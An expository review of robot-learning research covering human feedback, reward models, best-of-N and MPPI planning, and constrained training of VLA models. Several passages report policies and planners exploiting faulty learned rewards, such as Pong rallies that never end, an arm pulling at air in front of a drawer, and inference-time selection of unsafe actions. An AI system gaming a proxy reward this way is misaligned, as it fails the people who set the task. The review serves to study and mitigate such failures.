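In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a real Sawyer arm to stack objects of various shapes, lift cloth and insert a USB plug. To define a task, a person moves through the video of an attempt and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to finishing, with the top of the scale reserved for success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

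People agreed on which moments of an attempt were better but drew their curves on different scales. The reward model therefore learns mostly from how frames rank within one attempt. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, training pushes the model to score the first frame at least 0.1 higher. Training also pushes the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7.

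The model then scores over 400 hours of the robot's stored experience from many tasks, and a policy learns from these recordings without moving the arm. When the team ran the early policies on the real robot, they often produced undesired behaviours to which the model gave high rewards. Cabi and colleagues call these "delusions". People drew curves for some of these attempts, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. The model's predictions were usually satisfactory after two or three rounds. The team corrected the delusions it saw on the robot, so an error that nobody noticed could have remained.

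Sketching also suits fewer tasks than comparison does. Cabi and colleagues note that people would find it hard to draw a curve for a task in which speed matters or the movements repeat.

### Why recent behaviour is worth labelling

Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on feedback from the start of training. The model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced "bizarre behavior". In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. A program that knew the true reward gave the feedback in these tests, so human error did not cause the failures.

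A larger set of early labels may not help much. Suppose the starting policy performs some exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand labelled attempts will probably contain no example of it, and ten thousand will contain one on average. If training on the faulty reward then makes the exploit appear in half of all attempts, ten newly labelled attempts will include about five examples. The robot described earlier, which asked a person about its most likely successes, benefited from the same effect.

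New labels correct the reward model only where people can recognise the fault. OpenAI's system kept requesting feedback as behaviour improved, so people could judge the hovering hand repeatedly and still be fooled.

### What different kinds of feedback can catch

| Feedback | Human effort | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | A few seconds per pair | A worse way of moving, as well as a worse result | Anything hidden from the camera |
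| Labelling success | One answer per attempt or image | An attempt that ends in failure | Rough handling on the way to success |
| Scoring progress | Watching the whole attempt | A mistake or setback partway through | Excessive force, and often poor speed |
| Taking over the robot | Supervision throughout practice | A bad situation before it becomes a failure | A false success in the reward |

Taking over is the only one of these forms of feedback that directly shows the robot what to do instead. It can also prevent damage during practice, whereas the others usually judge an attempt after it ends. But a takeover changes the robot's experience, and the reward for that experience still comes from another source.

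### Taking over during practice

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system built around human takeovers. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes control with a 3D mouse if the robot gets stuck or nears a situation it can't recover from. The software adds these corrections to two collections, the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and trains on equal amounts from each. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.

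Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The final policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, including inserting a memory card and passing an object between two arms. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%, although on most tasks they had as many corrections to learn from.

On three tasks, the team also varied the human data. The table gives success rates.

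| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations and a continuing pull towards them | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row uses the method that Rajeswaran and colleagues developed for the simulated hand. On the first two tasks, having an operator correct the robot's mistakes helped far more than collecting ten times as many demonstrations. Flipping is too fast for an operator to intervene usefully, but demonstrations were enough for that task.

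The reward came from a separate success classifier for each task. An operator collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in roughly five minutes, and the trained classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate. That may not be accurate enough for an attempt that lasts 100 steps, with a new image at each. If the classifier mislabeled 5% of images of the unfinished task as successes, at random, over 99% of failed attempts would contain at least one false success. In practice, errors tend to occur together in similar images, so fewer attempts would contain one. Luo and colleagues still collected extra examples when a classifier produced false positives or false negatives. They also had one result that did not depend on a classifier, because the computer started up after the robot had assembled parts of the computer's motherboard.

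Human help can also distort what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because the value network then overestimates future reward. Presumably the network assigns a high value to the robot's position before the takeover, even though the success that followed depended on the operator's skill.

Later work has extended these methods. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value network's estimates around the operator's actions and uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists two systems that fine-tune VLA models with human help: ConRFT, which combines imitation with learned value estimates, and HAPO, which uses takeovers to steer the model away from unsatisfactory movements.

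*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines human help with progress scores from a model called VLAC. Given two images and an instruction, VLAC estimates how much closer the task is to completion in the second image than in the first. Its training data includes image pairs in reverse order, so that it learns to give negative scores when the robot undoes its work. On four real-world tasks, training with these scores raised the success rate from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

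The team then added three grades of help: replaying recorded demonstrations, returning the robot to a chosen situation to explore from there, and having a person guide its exploration. This made learning about 50% more efficient and raised final success to as much as 100%. Zhai and colleagues describe human intervention as "more of an art than a science", so the gain may depend on the operator. VLAC's scores may also be unreliable outside the four tasks, since Wu and colleagues found that the released model could not distinguish success from failure on LIBERO.

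### Asking several questions about one pair

In a long task, people may find it hard to decide which of two attempts is better overall. Suppose one robot picks up toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities that matter, such as hygiene, speed or damage, and choose the better attempt on each. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores an attempt on it, using the Bradley–Terry formula separately for each quality.

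They used these scores to train π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. As in RECAP, the model learns to reproduce both good and bad attempts, with each attempt's score written into its instructions. At run time, the operator requests high scores. The table gives success rates on a real arm, with 20 trials per method and task.

| Training | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in the right bowl | Average |
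|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall choice per pair | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| A choice for each named quality | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The number of answers does not explain the difference on the toast task. The named-quality method used 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, and the overall method used 1,492 answers, each about a different comparison. Each answer took about half as long when people judged several qualities after watching a pair once.

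Policies trained only on success put plates in the right places but often dropped them, because their reward did not cover careful placement. Naming careful placement as a criterion added it to the reward. People also changed their criteria as the robot improved. When judging folded shorts, they first checked whether the robot had made each fold, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment.

Torne and colleagues argue that merging the scores for different qualities into one number invites reward hacking. In a simulated sorting task, a policy trained on the averaged scores succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% when the scores stayed separate. The two policies also used different training methods, so the gap can't be attributed to reward hacking alone.

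A quality that nobody names still receives no score, and people are unlikely to name one they can't see, such as grip force. Someone must also choose which scores to request at run time. If these are far outside the range in the training data, the model has no examples of the behaviour they should produce.

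## Does picking the best-scored action at run time cause the same failure?

A robot can also use a reward model after training, to choose among actions that a finished policy proposes. The policy's weights don't change, so it can't learn to exploit the reward model. But the robot's behaviour now depends on both, and it can shift towards actions that the reward model overrates.

### Choosing among candidates

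In best-of-N selection, a VLA model samples N short action sequences for the same camera image and instruction. A reward model, which this literature usually calls a verifier, scores each sequence. The robot executes the highest-scoring one, takes a new image and repeats the process.

Picking the best-scored action at run time often works. Kwok, Agia and colleagues raised a real arm's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 35% to 60% (*RoboMonkey*, 2025). Zhang and Shah sampled five candidates at a time and chose the one closest to a path that a vision-language model had drawn on the first image (*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, 2026). This raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real arms. Park, Kim and colleagues report gains of up to 13.6 percentage points with a small scorer trained on a policy's own successes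 and failures (*DiVeR*, 2026).

The benefit depends on the scorer. In real-arm tests by Kwok and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials with an older scorer, V-GPS, and 35% without any scorer, a difference of only two trials in 40. They also found that the error of the chosen action kept falling as the number of candidates rose to 10,000, but they measured this with an ideal scorer that always picked the action closest to the demonstrator's.

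Picking the best-scored action changes how often the robot takes each action, much as training does. Suppose a policy flips the brick once in a hundred tries, and the scorer rates every flip above every proper lift. The robot then flips the brick whenever at least one of the N candidates is a flip, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is 5% with 5 candidates and 53% with 75.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scored output to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Wan and colleagues say a score used to rank actions needs only good average accuracy, because the policy proposes its candidates without access to the score. Picking the highest-scored of many candidates weakens that argument, since it favours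 the ones the scorer overrates most.

Sampling-based planning applies the same idea to longer sequences. In model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the planner samples N plans at each step, predicts the outcome of each with a simulator or world model, and adds up the predicted rewards to get a total Ĵᵢ for plan i. It then weights each plan in proportion to exp(Ĵᵢ/λ), the same form as the reweighting formula for trained policies. The robot executes the first action of the weighted average and plans again. A large λ gives all plans nearly equal weight, so the planner favors high-scoring plans only slightly. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, and MPPI becomes best-of-N selection over plans.

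### Sixty simulated tasks with a faulty scorer

In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with scorers whose errors they controlled (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*). They used π0.5 on 60 tasks from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark that checks safety constraints at every step. The robot must grasp objects in safe places and avoid obstacles and simulated human hands.

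The scorer was a physics simulation that ran each candidate for five control steps and averaged two scores, one for task progress and one that fell with each predicted safety violation. The team gave it one of three faults: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. These faults affected only the scoring, and the robot acted in the correct simulation. The team also rescored each chosen action without the fault.

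With a single candidate, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes and violated a constraint in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and a perfect scorer, these figures improved to 49.8% and 4.5%. With the faulty scorers, they averaged 47.0% and 9.1%. Selection still helped, but the faults eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

In some tasks, adding candidates made the robot worse.

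| Task or group | Fault in the scorer | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Handing over a soda can | Wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Working with a person, reworded instructions | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding static obstacles | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |

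Khattar and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and violations with the banana rose from 4 episodes to 8. When they repeated the two group comparisons with 18 runs per task instead of 10, the decline in the tasks with a person remained (77% to 64%), but the decline in the obstacle tasks was weaker. The predicted reward also fell in both groups between 30 and 75 candidates, so neither group shows the usual pattern of a rising proxy and a falling true reward. A task with a frying pan comes closer to that pattern, since the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between 5 and 75 candidates while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed that task with the faulty scorer, but always did with a perfect one.

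Engineers can also train the chosen actions back into the policy, which makes the shift permanent. Zhang and Shah do this, and so do Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) in *Verify, Act, Distill*. Hiratsuka and colleagues had a VLA model execute a score-weighted average of eight candidates, which raised its success rate on LIBERO from 54.1% to 76.4%. They then trained the model on the actions from its successful attempts, and it reached 70.6% with one candidate and no scorer. Both methods keep only attempts that complete the task. The robot completed the banana task in every episode, including those with violations, so such a filter would have kept the unsafe attempts as training examples.

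### Accepted and missed violations

An unsafe action can get the highest score in two ways. In the first, which Khattar and colleagues call an accepted unsafe choice, the scorer predicts the violation but the action's task score outweighs the penalty. For example, an unsafe action with a safety score of −0.2 and a task score of 0.5 averages 0.15, while a safe action with a safety score of 0 and a task score of 0.2 averages only 0.1. This can happen even with a perfect scorer, and engineers can prevent it by penalising violations more heavily or by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation.

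In a missed unsafe choice, the scorer predicts no violation for the selected action, but the action causes one. Discarding candidates with predicted violations would not change this choice. The remaining candidates all have perfect safety scores, so the one with the highest total score also has the highest task score.

These misses became more common as N grew. Khattar and colleagues replayed the same recorded decisions with the filter on and wrong object positions in the scorer. The filter let through an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 decisions with 75 candidates. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the N = 5 count leaves out because none of the first 5 candidates passed the filter. In separate runs without the filter, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A filter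 that also required some predicted clearance around obstacles might catch a few more unsafe actions, but the study didn't test one.

### The drawer that stayed shut

Khattar and colleagues wrote their scorer by hand, whereas *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied scorers trained on human preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. A policy cloned from ten scripted demonstrations already opened it in 10 of 10 runs. The MPPI planner then sampled 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan at each step and weighted them by the learned score. It predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so any errors in the predicted scores came from the scorer.

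One author compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better. The choices agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the author could decide, and the scorer trained on them predicted 97% of the choices held back for testing. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search, where the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle. The true return with hard search was 216, 76% below the cloned policy's 898. The same hard search with a perfect scorer reached 1,090.

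The author could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by their true returns, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did so with only the 245 decided pairs, also in their true order. A planner mostly compares plans that differ slightly, so it depends on the distinctions that are hardest for a person to make.

Accuracy on held-out labels therefore did not reveal this failure. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 computer-generated labels, predicted 88% of held-out choices correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own candidates. Best-of-N selection had the same weakness. With a scorer trained on 500 such labels, choosing from 16 candidate actions gave a return of 530, compared with 755 for executing one noisy candidate without selection. With 2,000 labels, selection helped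 at every N.

Search did harm in some cases, but on a window-opening task it helped with every number of labels tested. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that, for planners that use learned value estimates, correcting overestimated values matters more than improving predictions of what happens next.

### How far can the planner move?

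Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how much a wrong scorer can mislead a planner. Let Jᵢ be the true return of plan i and eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ the scorer's error. Give each of the N plans a weight wᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1. Equal weights of 1 mean no search. The true gain from searching is then

Δ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1) Jᵢ,

and the predicted gain Δ̂ is the same sum with Ĵᵢ in place of Jᵢ. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors. Because the terms wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, subtracting the average error ē from every eᵢ changes nothing:

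Δ̂ − Δ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists of numbers, then gives

|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ σₑ · s,

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans and s = √((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²) is the distance the planner has moved from equal weights. An error that affects all plans equally does no harm, since it doesn't change σₑ.

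Best-of-N selection gives one plan a weight of N and the rest zero, so s = √(N − 1), or about 16 for the best of 256 plans. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is typically about 2.8 above the average. A true gain is then certain only if σₑ is below about 2.8/16 ≈ 0.18. If the planner instead picks at random from the best 16 plans, the predicted gain falls to about 2, but s falls to √15 ≈ 3.9. This raises the limit on σₑ to about 0.5, nearly three times as high.

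The bound describes the worst case. For best-of-N, it is exact only when the scorer overrates the winning plan and makes the same error on all the others. Random errors would usually do much less harm. But adding candidates weakens the guarantee, because s grows with the square root of N, while the highest of N scores drawn from a bell curve rises far more slowly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showing that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a threshold.

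### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two repairs with 75 candidates. The first, soft best-of-N, picks candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂ᵢ/σ), where R̂ᵢ is its score, σ is a typical spread of scores and β sets how strongly selection favours high scores. With the arm too weak, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the arm too strong, β = 8 gave similar gains. With wrong object positions, the best setting, β = 2, gained about one percentage point. Because the best β differs by fault, an engineer who doesn't know which fault the scorer has can't tell which β to use.

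Both of the larger gains brought safe completion above the 49.8% that a perfect scorer achieved with ordinary best-of-N, so some randomness may help for reasons unrelated to scorer errors, such as the scorer's five-step horizon. Chance could also explain a difference of this size.

The second repair reweights the safety and task scores, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which recalibrates the weights of several reward models for language models. In the tasks with a person and reworded instructions, the new weights reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% with 30 candidates to 86% with 75. Across all held-out tasks, the new weights barely helped when the arm was too strong. When it was too weak, they reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With wrong object positions, the fitted weight on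 safety was zero, so predicted violations had no effect on selection.

### Ensembles and a limit on search

An ensemble is a set of scorers trained separately on the same labels. Bakshi and Bose used the average of five scores minus their standard deviation, which penalises plans on which the scorers disagree. They also tested a limit on search derived from their bound. To set it, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the scorer orders a fraction c of them the same way, its correlation with the true return is roughly

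ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the spread of its errors is about √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of its scores. The planner then uses the weights with the best guaranteed gain for that spread. If c is one half or less, it doesn't search at all.

The table gives the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets. The last task is sliding a plate.

| Method | Drawer, 500 generated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 generated labels |
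|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, one scorer | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Search limited by 100 ranked pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The ensemble of five scorers worked where the planner found states that the scorers rated differently. It failed elsewhere because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

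The limit on search prevented every failure in the table, but it never beat the cloned policy there. With the human labels, it allowed no search at all. It also removed much of the benefit of search on the window task, where search was safe.

In these results, a simulator ranked the 100 pairs by true return. When the author who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check could not reveal a bias that the scorer shared with the labeller. The other author's rankings limited the planner to very little search, and the drawer opened every time. Correcting the labeller's rankings for their many ties also restored 10 successes in 10.

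Bakshi and Bose got a larger improvement from changing which clips people would label. They kept the total at 500 generated labels but used half of them on the planner's own attempts. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504, and adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

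## Can constraints limit the harm when the reward is wrong?

A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and limits a separately measured quantity, such as contact force. A stacking arm could still learn to flip its brick, but it would have to do so without exceeding the force limit.

### How training enforces a limit

Write J(π) for a policy's expected reward, C(π) for its expected cost per attempt and d for the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves

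maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which charges the policy a price λ, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost and adjusts that price during training:

1. The software sets λ to zero or a small positive number.
2. It trains the policy to increase J(π) − λ · C(π).
3. It measures the average cost and changes λ to max(0, λ + k · (C(π) − d)), where k is a step size.
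4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, so λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose an arm is learning to open a drawer, the cost is its peak force f in newtons, and the limit is 20. Pulling harder opens the drawer sooner, up to a point, so let the reward be f − f²/80, which is highest at 40 N. For a given λ, the best force is then 40 · (1 − λ). With k = 0.01, training proceeds like this:

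| Updates so far | λ | Best force | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 N | 20 N |
| 1 | 0.20 | 32 N | 12 N |
| 2 | 0.32 | 27.2 N | 7.2 N |
| 3 | 0.39 | 24.3 N | 4.3 N |
| 10 | 0.50 | 20.1 N | 0.1 N |

A fixed penalty of 0.5 per newton would have worked equally well here, but only for this reward. If a fault tripled the reward for pulling, the best force under the fixed penalty would rise to 33 N, whereas the Lagrangian method would raise λ to 1.5 and bring the force back to 20 N. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, as happened when Khattar and colleagues' scorer accepted violations it had predicted. An adjustable multiplier can rise enough to offset the larger reward if training runs long enough.

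### Constrained training of VLA models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA model that controls a mobile robot in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Their costs covered five kinds of violation:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
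- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

They set the limit at 20% of the final cost under ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, with the average cost per attempt in brackets.

| Training | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
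| Reward only | 82.2% (12.4) | 91.2% (7.1) | 60.5% (43.4) |
| Reward minus a fixed penalty | 75.0% (4.8) | 91.8% (7.5) | 45.0% (18.2) |
| Lagrangian method | 86.5% (1.9) | 92.8% (0.4) | 63.7% (8.1) |

Total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower with the Lagrangian method than with the reward alone, and success rates were slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties of several sizes, but none that met the limit matched the Lagrangian method's success rate.

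In tests on scenes where success was almost impossible, the reward-only policy kept colliding with things and had an average cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for the constrained policy. This suggests that the constrained policy's learned caution did not depend on doing the task well.

But meeting the limit did not make the robot safe. A cost of 8.1 means about eight recorded violations per fetching attempt. The policy also learned to avoid only the hazards present in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the hazards, its cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the cost of fetching to 15.3. They ran a constrained policy on a real two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but no violation counts.

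*SafeDojo* (2026) moves constrained training into a learned world model, so the robot doesn't have to hit real obstacles to learn to avoid them. One network estimates the reward from the imagined video, and another estimates the probability that each action will touch an obstacle. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, the robot finished without a collision in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA's method and 39.0% for imitation alone. When the obstacles were placed differently from those in training, SafeDojo scored 49.6% and SafeVLA's method 49.5%. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo averaged 70% collision-free success over five tasks.

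Training in *SafeDojo* updated the multiplier only 20 to 100 times. Each update could lower it by at most 0.01, because the cost lies between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05. On one task, collision-free success was 58% when the multiplier started at 0.2, but 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. With so few updates, the method still depends on someone choosing a good initial multiplier.

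*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) switches between pursuing reward and improving safety, rather than trading reward against cost in every situation. It estimates the worst safety margin the robot would face if it acted as safely as it could from now on. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, training ignores the reward and teaches the policy to raise the estimate. In a simulated task where a Franka arm reaches past an obstacle, the arm arrived without a violation in 45% of attempts, compared with 34% for SafeVLA's method and 10% for unconstrained training. The average cost was 3.5, 13.4 and 45.0 respectively.

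None of these studies trained a policy on a deliberately faulty task reward. They show that constraints can reduce violations when the reward is roughly right, which is weaker evidence than a test with a reward that encourages damage would provide.

### Limits that hold at every step

The Lagrangian method limits an average. If an arm presses with 10 N in 95% of its attempts and 210 N in the other 5%, its average peak force is 20 N, which meets the limit in the drawer example. The robot can also exceed the limit during training, before the multiplier has risen far enough. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that unsafe exploration by a robot has physical consequences, unlike text generation.

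Engineers can instead enforce limits while the robot is moving, whatever policy it runs. The simplest version is a motor controller that caps speed and force and stops the arm when a sensor reading is too high. A control barrier function intervenes earlier. Let h be the remaining margin, here the force limit minus the current force. A filter lets an action through only if it predicts that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now),

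where α is between 0 and 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction α per step, so it never falls below zero. If the policy requests an action that breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the closest action that obeys it.

Suppose the limit is 20 N, the arm is pressing with 10 N and α is 0.2. The filter then lets the force rise by at most 2 N in the next step. If it assumes that the surface pushes back with 2 N for each millimetre, it allows a movement of 1 mm. But if the surface is actually ten times as stiff, that millimetre adds 20 N, and the arm presses with 30 N. The filter's guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of its stiffness value and sensor readings. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) includes a force filter of this type among its comparison methods, using a stiffness value identified for each task.

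Tests of one such filter, AEGIS, gave opposite results. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, added it to the VLA model π0.5 and raised the share of attempts without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. *SafeDojo* added it to another VLA model, and collision-free success fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. That model had already trained on collision-free demonstrations, so the filter had less to correct. The test also came from the developers of a competing method. *SafeDojo* argues that barrier functions need more precise geometry and camera calibration than a robot is likely to have in an unfamiliar place.

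Checking one step at a time can also lead the robot into a dead end. An arm carrying a full cup could move between two vases without touching either, then be unable to get out without hitting one. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, therefore rank a VLA model's candidate actions partly by whether the model could still finish the task safely afterwards. In six settings on SafeVLA's benchmark, this lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original.

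### Successes that break a safety rule

Most VLA models train without any of these limits, and the usual benchmarks report only whether they finish the task. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored 24 such policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They checked each attempt against up to eight rules. For instance, contact forces had to stay below 200 N, objects not involved in the task could move no more than 5 mm, and a carried object could tilt no more than 15 degrees. The thresholds came from hardware limits, earlier benchmarks and a technical specification for robots that work beside people. A rule did not apply if the task required breaking it, as when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

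On LIBERO, each of the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its attempts. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful attempts broke a rule. Among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting scenes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of attempts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%, so the more capable policies were about as likely to break a rule as the others. Two LIBERO policies trained with reinforcement learning broke rules in 22% and 24% of attempts, about as often as policies trained only to imitate people.

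In one kitchen task, taking an object from a drawer and putting it on the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task makes the violation unavoidable or the rule is too strict. The difference matters for constrained training because, if no policy can do the task within the limit, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs any reward for success, and training drives the robot towards doing nothing.

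Labels for violations can improve a policy even without a formal constraint. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts by π0.5. The two attempts in each pair started from the same scene, but only one obeyed the rules, and the policy was trained to prefer that one. Over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy could not have learned this preference from a reward for success alone, because both attempts in each pair succeeded.

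In a typical violating attempt on LIBERO, the force stayed above the limit for no more than one control step at a time, with little gradual rise beforehand. A controller that reacts only after reading an excessive force would therefore often be too late. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these peaks may be physics engine errors. In their small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, though they could score only two kinds of rule from video.

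### ManiGuard and the real arm

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules that are separate from the goal. Some rules forbid an event, such as toppling an object while taking another from a crowded table, and others require a set order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. The six groups of tasks also cover drawers, stacks of tableware, containers with lids and dirty dishes. Peng and colleagues wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program checks the rules at every step against the simulator's exact state, without a learned judge.

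They also generated 8,000 demonstrations that complete the tasks without breaking a rule, and trained VLA models to imitate them. The table shows three models before and after this training, with 600 attempts in each row.

| Model | Touched a task object | Broke a rule | Broke a rule, if it touched an object | Succeeded safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
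| π0.5, after | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| π0, before | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| π0, after | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, after | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

Before training, the models broke no rules in about 80% of attempts, largely because they often touched nothing. Training made all three less likely to break a rule once they touched an object. But π0 and SmolVLA broke rules more often overall, because they now touched objects in far more attempts. The trained models, including a fourth, GR00T N1.6, broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful attempts.

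Training on more of the same demonstrations did not solve the problem. With 8 demonstrations per drawer task, π0.5 broke a rule in 35% of the attempts in which it touched an object. The rate was 42% with 32 demonstrations and 30% with 40. Stating the rule in the instruction during both training and testing helped all three models tested on the jar tasks, but it made π0.5 less safe on the stacking tasks.

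Peng and colleagues then compared simulation with a physical Franka arm. They ran three of the trained models on a crowded-table task and a shortened drawer task, first in the original scene and then with the target object's appearance or the objects' positions changed. They made 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on the real arm for each of the twelve combinations of model, task and scene. Across the twelve, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations.

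| Task and scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, original | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Crowded table, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, original | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the changed drawer scene, even the ranking of the models reversed between simulation and the real arm. π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation (4 of 30, against 9 for GR00T) but the most on the real arm (19, against 4 for GR00T).

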